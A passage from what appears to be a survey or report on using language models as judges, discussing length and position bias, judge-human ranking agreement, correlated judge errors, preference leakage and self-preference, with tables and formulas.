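Yorke's new instructions changed many of GPT-4.1's verdicts but barely moved the average score. Replacing the judge can change much more. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges rank the same nine chatbots. Two judges nearly reproduced the human voters' ranking, while another reversed the order of 15 of the 36 pairs of chatbots. Judges also seem to differ in how much they favor long answers, although two audits from 2026 disagree about whether current models favor them at all.

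### Two audits of length bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers, including models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each judge, they correlated the difference in length between the two answers in each MT-Bench pair with the judge's verdict. The highest correlation, for GPT-4o mini, was 0.010, and all but three were below 0.005. Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has become much less of a practical concern, though they warn that other prompts or tasks could bring it back.

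*Judging the Judges* measured length bias by having Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. Each judge then compared the long version of each answer with the original. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. An unbiased judge should call a tie and score zero.

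All five judges in this second audit also appear in the first, so a different choice of judges can't explain the conflict:

| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict, MT-Bench | Bias score, padded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

With only 50 pairs, the scores in the last column have a margin of error of up to 0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the padded answers, but Claude's preference for the shorter ones could be chance. All five judges could also recognize real completeness, choosing the full answer over a version cut to about 40% of its length at least 88% of the time.

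The two measures capture different things. In ordinary pairs, one answer is often plainly better, and a judge may choose it regardless of length. In padded pairs, the answers differ in little besides length. Suppose a judge favors longer answers by 0.40 when two answers are equally good and ignores length otherwise. If the answers are equally good in a tenth of ordinary pairs, and length is unrelated to quality in the rest, the judge's overall preference for longer answers would be only 0.04.

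That is still about four times the highest correlation in the first audit, although the two scales are only roughly comparable. The explanation therefore holds only if very few MT-Bench pairs are close in quality. This seems unlikely, because the human raters in Zheng and colleagues' study often rated pairs as ties.

The correlations are also surprisingly close to zero. Longer answers to open questions often contain more information, so even an unbiased judge should tend to choose them. With the 2,391 MT-Bench pairs that Norman and colleagues used, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, yet all 21 correlations were below 0.011.

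The order of the answers may partly explain this result. The judges compared each pair in both orders, and if the software swapped the answers without reversing the length difference, the two orders would cancel out and every judge would appear unbiased. Such mistakes are easy to make. The original analysis in *Judging the Judges* confused an answer's position with its length, and one passage in the corrected paper still describes all five judges as preferring the shorter versions.

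Both results could be correct, but the near-zero correlations are weak evidence that length won't affect a judge's choice when two answers are about equally good, as they often are in comparisons between DPO variants.

A judge can also score near zero while reacting strongly to length in both directions. Researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University found that changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's verdict 36.6% of the time, according to a November 2026 EconoTimes news report, *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o had almost no net preference for padded answers. Both findings can hold if some reversals favor the longer answer and others the shorter one.

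### When length bias changes a ranking

Length bias does little to a ranking when answers are equally long, and even when they are not, a biased judge can still rank the systems correctly. In a simple model, the log-odds that the judge prefers system $A$ to system $B$ depend on the difference in quality, $q$, and on the difference in the logarithm of average answer length, $L$:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{1-P(A \text{ beats } B)} = (q_A - q_B) + \lambda\,(\ln L_A - \ln L_B)$$

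Here $\lambda$ is the judge's length bias. The bias reverses the order of two systems only if it favors the worse one by more than the difference in quality. When the better system also writes the longer answers, the bias exaggerates its lead but does not change the order.

The answer lengths in the SimPO paper give a sense of scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.40 means that it chose an answer 2.8 times as long about 70% of the time, counting ties as half, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.8. Suppose such a judge compared the methods trained from Mistral-Instruct, and all of them were equally good:

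- R-DPO's answers are 1% shorter than DPO's, so R-DPO would win 49.7% of comparisons with DPO.
- SimPO's are 21% longer, and it would win 54%.
- CPO's are 79% longer, and it would win 62%.

With Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12, CPO would win only 47%, so changing the judge alone would move its win rate by 15 points. These figures assume that the bias grows with the logarithm of length, and the actual judge, GPT-4 Turbo, may have had a different bias. But most of the nine methods on Mistral-Instruct had nearly equal raw win rates, so even a much weaker bias could reorder them.

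Position bias is easier to remove than length bias, because a researcher can swap the order of the answers, but length is part of the answer itself. Among the judges in Norman and colleagues' audit, Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias, choosing one position about 69% of the time instead of 50%. It was also the most consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 when asked the same questions again, so repeating a question would not reveal the bias. Asking it in both orders does, and averaging the two orders largely cancels the effect on a ranking.

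### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim compared judges with people directly. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons from 2025 in which a user had voted for one of two answers, covering nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairs. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. A system won if the judge chose it both times. Otherwise the result was normally a tie. Han and Kim then fitted Bradley-Terry models to the human votes and to each judge's verdicts.

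They had registered their predictions before collecting these verdicts. One prediction was that judges would disagree with people on many individual comparisons but still rank the systems similarly, with a median rank correlation above 0.8. The observed median correlation was 0.67.

| Judge | Cohen's κ with the votes | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
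| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is usually lower than Spearman's correlation, the measure used for AlpacaEval's 0.98. The five judges' Spearman correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.97, with a median of 0.78.

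Cohen's κ measures agreement on individual comparisons beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges in Norman and colleagues' audit scored 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench. The audit also reports that a judge with 85% agreement on this benchmark has a κ of only about 0.48. Most of the gap comes from ties, which the audit's agreement figure excludes and its κ includes, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. With three possible verdicts and a one-in-three chance of agreeing by luck, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78.

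The cheaper judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, came closest to the voters, and the larger Claude models did worse. Han and Kim suggest that stronger models may prioritize correctness over presentation, unlike casual voters, but they cannot test this with their data. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning turned off, so its result may not be typical of the model.

Much of the difference in rankings seems to involve Anthropic's models. Voters ranked three Claude models at the bottom. On a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the judges GPT-6 Luna, Opus and Sonnet scored Anthropic's systems 0.25, 0.10 and 0.07 higher than voters did. These are the three judges with the lower rank correlations. Haiku and Flash-Lite scored Anthropic's systems 0.10 and 0.11 lower than voters did, but this did little to change the order because those systems were already at the bottom.

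DPO variants trained from one model share a provider, so a judge's preference for a provider's style should mostly cancel out among them. That could make their ranking more stable than the chatbots'. But the variants are also closer in quality, so smaller differences in length or formatting could reorder them. Han and Kim analyzed preferences by provider and did not test how much of each judge's preference was due to length.

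### What a second judge adds

Researchers without human votes often check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this method with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite on the 23 pairs of systems where people had a statistically clear preference. They counted how often a judge's result was also statistically clear, and how often that clear result matched the human preference.

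| Judge or judges | Pairs with a conclusion, out of 23 | Conclusions that matched the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agreeing | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agreeing | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agreeing | 8 | 7 |

On average, conclusions that two judges shared matched the votes 90% of the time, compared with 80% for one judge. But the improvement came entirely from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite didn't help, because each had one wrong conclusion and it was the same one. Requiring either of them to agree with Luna left conclusions for only eight of the 23 comparisons, and those eight were slightly less reliable than Haiku's or Flash-Lite's conclusions alone.

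Without human votes, agreement between Haiku and Luna looks the same as agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite. Frequent disagreement is more informative because it suggests that at least one of the two judges is unreliable, though it doesn't show which one.

Even with the largest samples available, Luna failed to reproduce the human preference reliably on 16 of the 23 pairs, Opus on eight and Sonnet on six. For 22 of the pairs, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough, while eight of the pairs needed at least 50 human votes. A larger sample reduces random error but not a judge's bias, so AlpacaEval's 805 instructions don't correct for it either.

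A panel of judges has a related one. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $r$, the average of $n$ judges has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,r\right)$$

Averaging eight judges cuts the variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/8$ if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, eight judges reduce the variance only as much as about 2.6 independent judges would, and adding more judges can't bring it below $0.3\,\sigma^2$.

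*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) found a similar pattern when it tested up to eight models as reviewers of 1,404 machine learning papers. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers as well as other people did. Together, the eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Reviewing papers differs from comparing chat answers, but the finding is a reason not to count each additional judge as an independent check.

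### The limits of one vote per comparison

Han and Kim's judges also tended to disagree with the voters on the same comparisons as one another. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all rejected the voter's choice in 15.8% of the comparisons where none of them called a tie. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened in 3.5%.

One vote per comparison cannot establish that the judges share a bias, though that is the natural explanation. Suppose one voter in five picks the answer that most people would reject, and three judges always pick the one that most people prefer. All three judges would then disagree with the vote 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% if their disagreements were independent, although none had made a mistake. Voter noise also lowers κ for every judge, including a perfect one.

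Noise matters less for the ranking of systems, since each pair has about 120 votes on average. But human voters had no statistically clear favorite in ten of the 33 pairs, and a second group of voters would probably have ordered some of the nine systems differently, so a rank correlation of 1 is an unrealistic standard. Han and Kim found that random disagreement, at each judge's observed rate, could have produced any of the five rank correlations. The consistent preferences for particular providers are better evidence of systematic differences than the correlations.

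Arena's team published a larger comparison of judges on September 30, 2026. According to Han and Kim, twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026. The judges agreed with one another far more often than with the human voter, and most of them favored their own answers and those of related models. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Human raters on MT-Bench agreed with one another far more often than that, though many of the models compared there differed widely in quality.

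Some of the disagreement between judges and voters is evidently systematic. Arena trained a reward model on millions of votes and reports that it predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than frontier judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. If the votes differed from the judges' verdicts only at random, training on votes could not have produced this advantage. Arena has an interest in the result, because the reward model is part of its automated evaluation service. The result also doesn't show that the voters are right, since a model could learn their taste for long or well-formatted answers.

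### Preference leakage

A judge may also favor a model because of where its training data came from. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025; later at ICLR 2026) tested this by using the same models to write training data and to judge the results.

They gave 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each model's answers. They did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The three models that wrote the answers then judged these "student" models in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

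The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. For students $i$ and $j$, with $\text{WR}(i,j)$ as student $i$'s win rate according to judge $j$, the score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{WR}(i,i) - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j) - A_j}{A_j}\right]$$

where $A_i$ is the average of student $i$'s win rates from the two judges. If GPT-4o and Gemini each gave their own student 60% and the other's student 40%, both averages would be 50% and the score would be 20%.

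| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large whenever Gemini is one of the two judges and absent when it isn't. Li, Sun and colleagues call the problem widespread, but the score can detect only differences between two judges. If GPT-4o and Llama both favor the style the student learned from GPT-4o, the student benefits under both judges and the score stays near zero. Replacing a GPT judge with a Llama judge might therefore fail to reveal a bias they share.

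The judges did not seem to recognize their own students, identifying them correctly between 30% and 53% of the time. But a small classifier identified with 82.4% accuracy which of three students had written an answer, so the students had picked up distinctive features. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. Surface features account for a good part of the bias, although this test did not isolate the effect of length.

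### GPT-4 as both labeler and judge

UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings and AlpacaEval 2's GPT-4 Turbo judge could create the same problem for many results that surveys cite. Two later experiments in *Preference Leakage* suggest that the effect is smaller in this setting.

First, the labeler and the judge are related but not identical. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as teachers, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged, and to 2.8% when the more distantly related GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro did.

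Second, DPO seems to pass on less of the bias than fine-tuning does. Li, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human-written data, sampled two answers from it for each prompt, and had GPT-4o or Gemini choose the better one for DPO training. The student was therefore trained on its teacher's preferences but not on the teacher's text. The score was 5.2%, the average of 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The AlpacaEval figure is small enough to be sampling error.

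Nobody has published a test of both conditions together, but the two experiments suggest a bias of a few points at most. That could still matter when a survey compares DPO with the SFT model, because only the DPO model has learned from GPT-4's ratings. It could also matter when a survey compares datasets, because a GPT-4 judge may favor a model trained on GPT-4's ratings over one trained on human ratings.

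Rankings of DPO variants are less exposed to leakage because all the variants usually learn from the same pairs. Leakage would still favor whichever method follows the labels most closely. In the SimPO paper, this concern applies only to the two Base setups, because PairRM chose the training pairs for the Instruct models.

Self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own answers, also affects such rankings less than one might expect. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and also wrote the baseline answers. A preference for its own answers would lower every model's win rate, but it should change the order only if it is stronger against some models than others.

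The size of this bias is also uncertain. A judge that gets a question wrong may favor any answer with the same mistake, whoever wrote it, and this can look like self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for a confound in earlier tests, and only 51% of the initial findings remained significant. Using a more capable judge may not remove whatever bias is real. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges that are good at distinguishing answers by quality can still strongly favor their own. In Han and Kim's study, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favored their own providers' systems, while Haiku did the opposite.

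### How many human labels a judge can save

A researcher who doesn't trust a judge can combine its verdicts with a smaller set of human labels. The researcher uses the labels to estimate the error in the judge's average verdict, then subtracts that error from the judge's average on the full set. Han and Kim cite a theorem by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) showing that such a correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates.

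With unlimited judge verdicts and the best possible weighting, the share of labels saved is $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Suppose a system answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the judge is right about 90% of those answers, so it makes as many mistakes as the system. Then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.44, which it reaches when the judge catches every wrong answer and errs only by rejecting right ones. A researcher who would have needed 1,000 labels would still need about 560.

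The condition may not apply to DPO variants, because a frontier judge is usually much more capable than a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But when the aim is to predict human preferences, the saving still depends on how often the judge agrees with people. If votes and verdicts are both evenly split and agree with probability $a$, the saving is

$$\rho^2 = (2a-1)^2$$

GPT-4 agreed with 85% of human votes on MT-Bench, excluding ties, and at that rate using it as a judge would reduce the number of human votes needed by 49%. For models of similar strength, agreement was closer to 70%, which would reduce the number by only 16%. A reliable comparison of two similar DPO variants would therefore need nearly as many human votes with the judge as without it.
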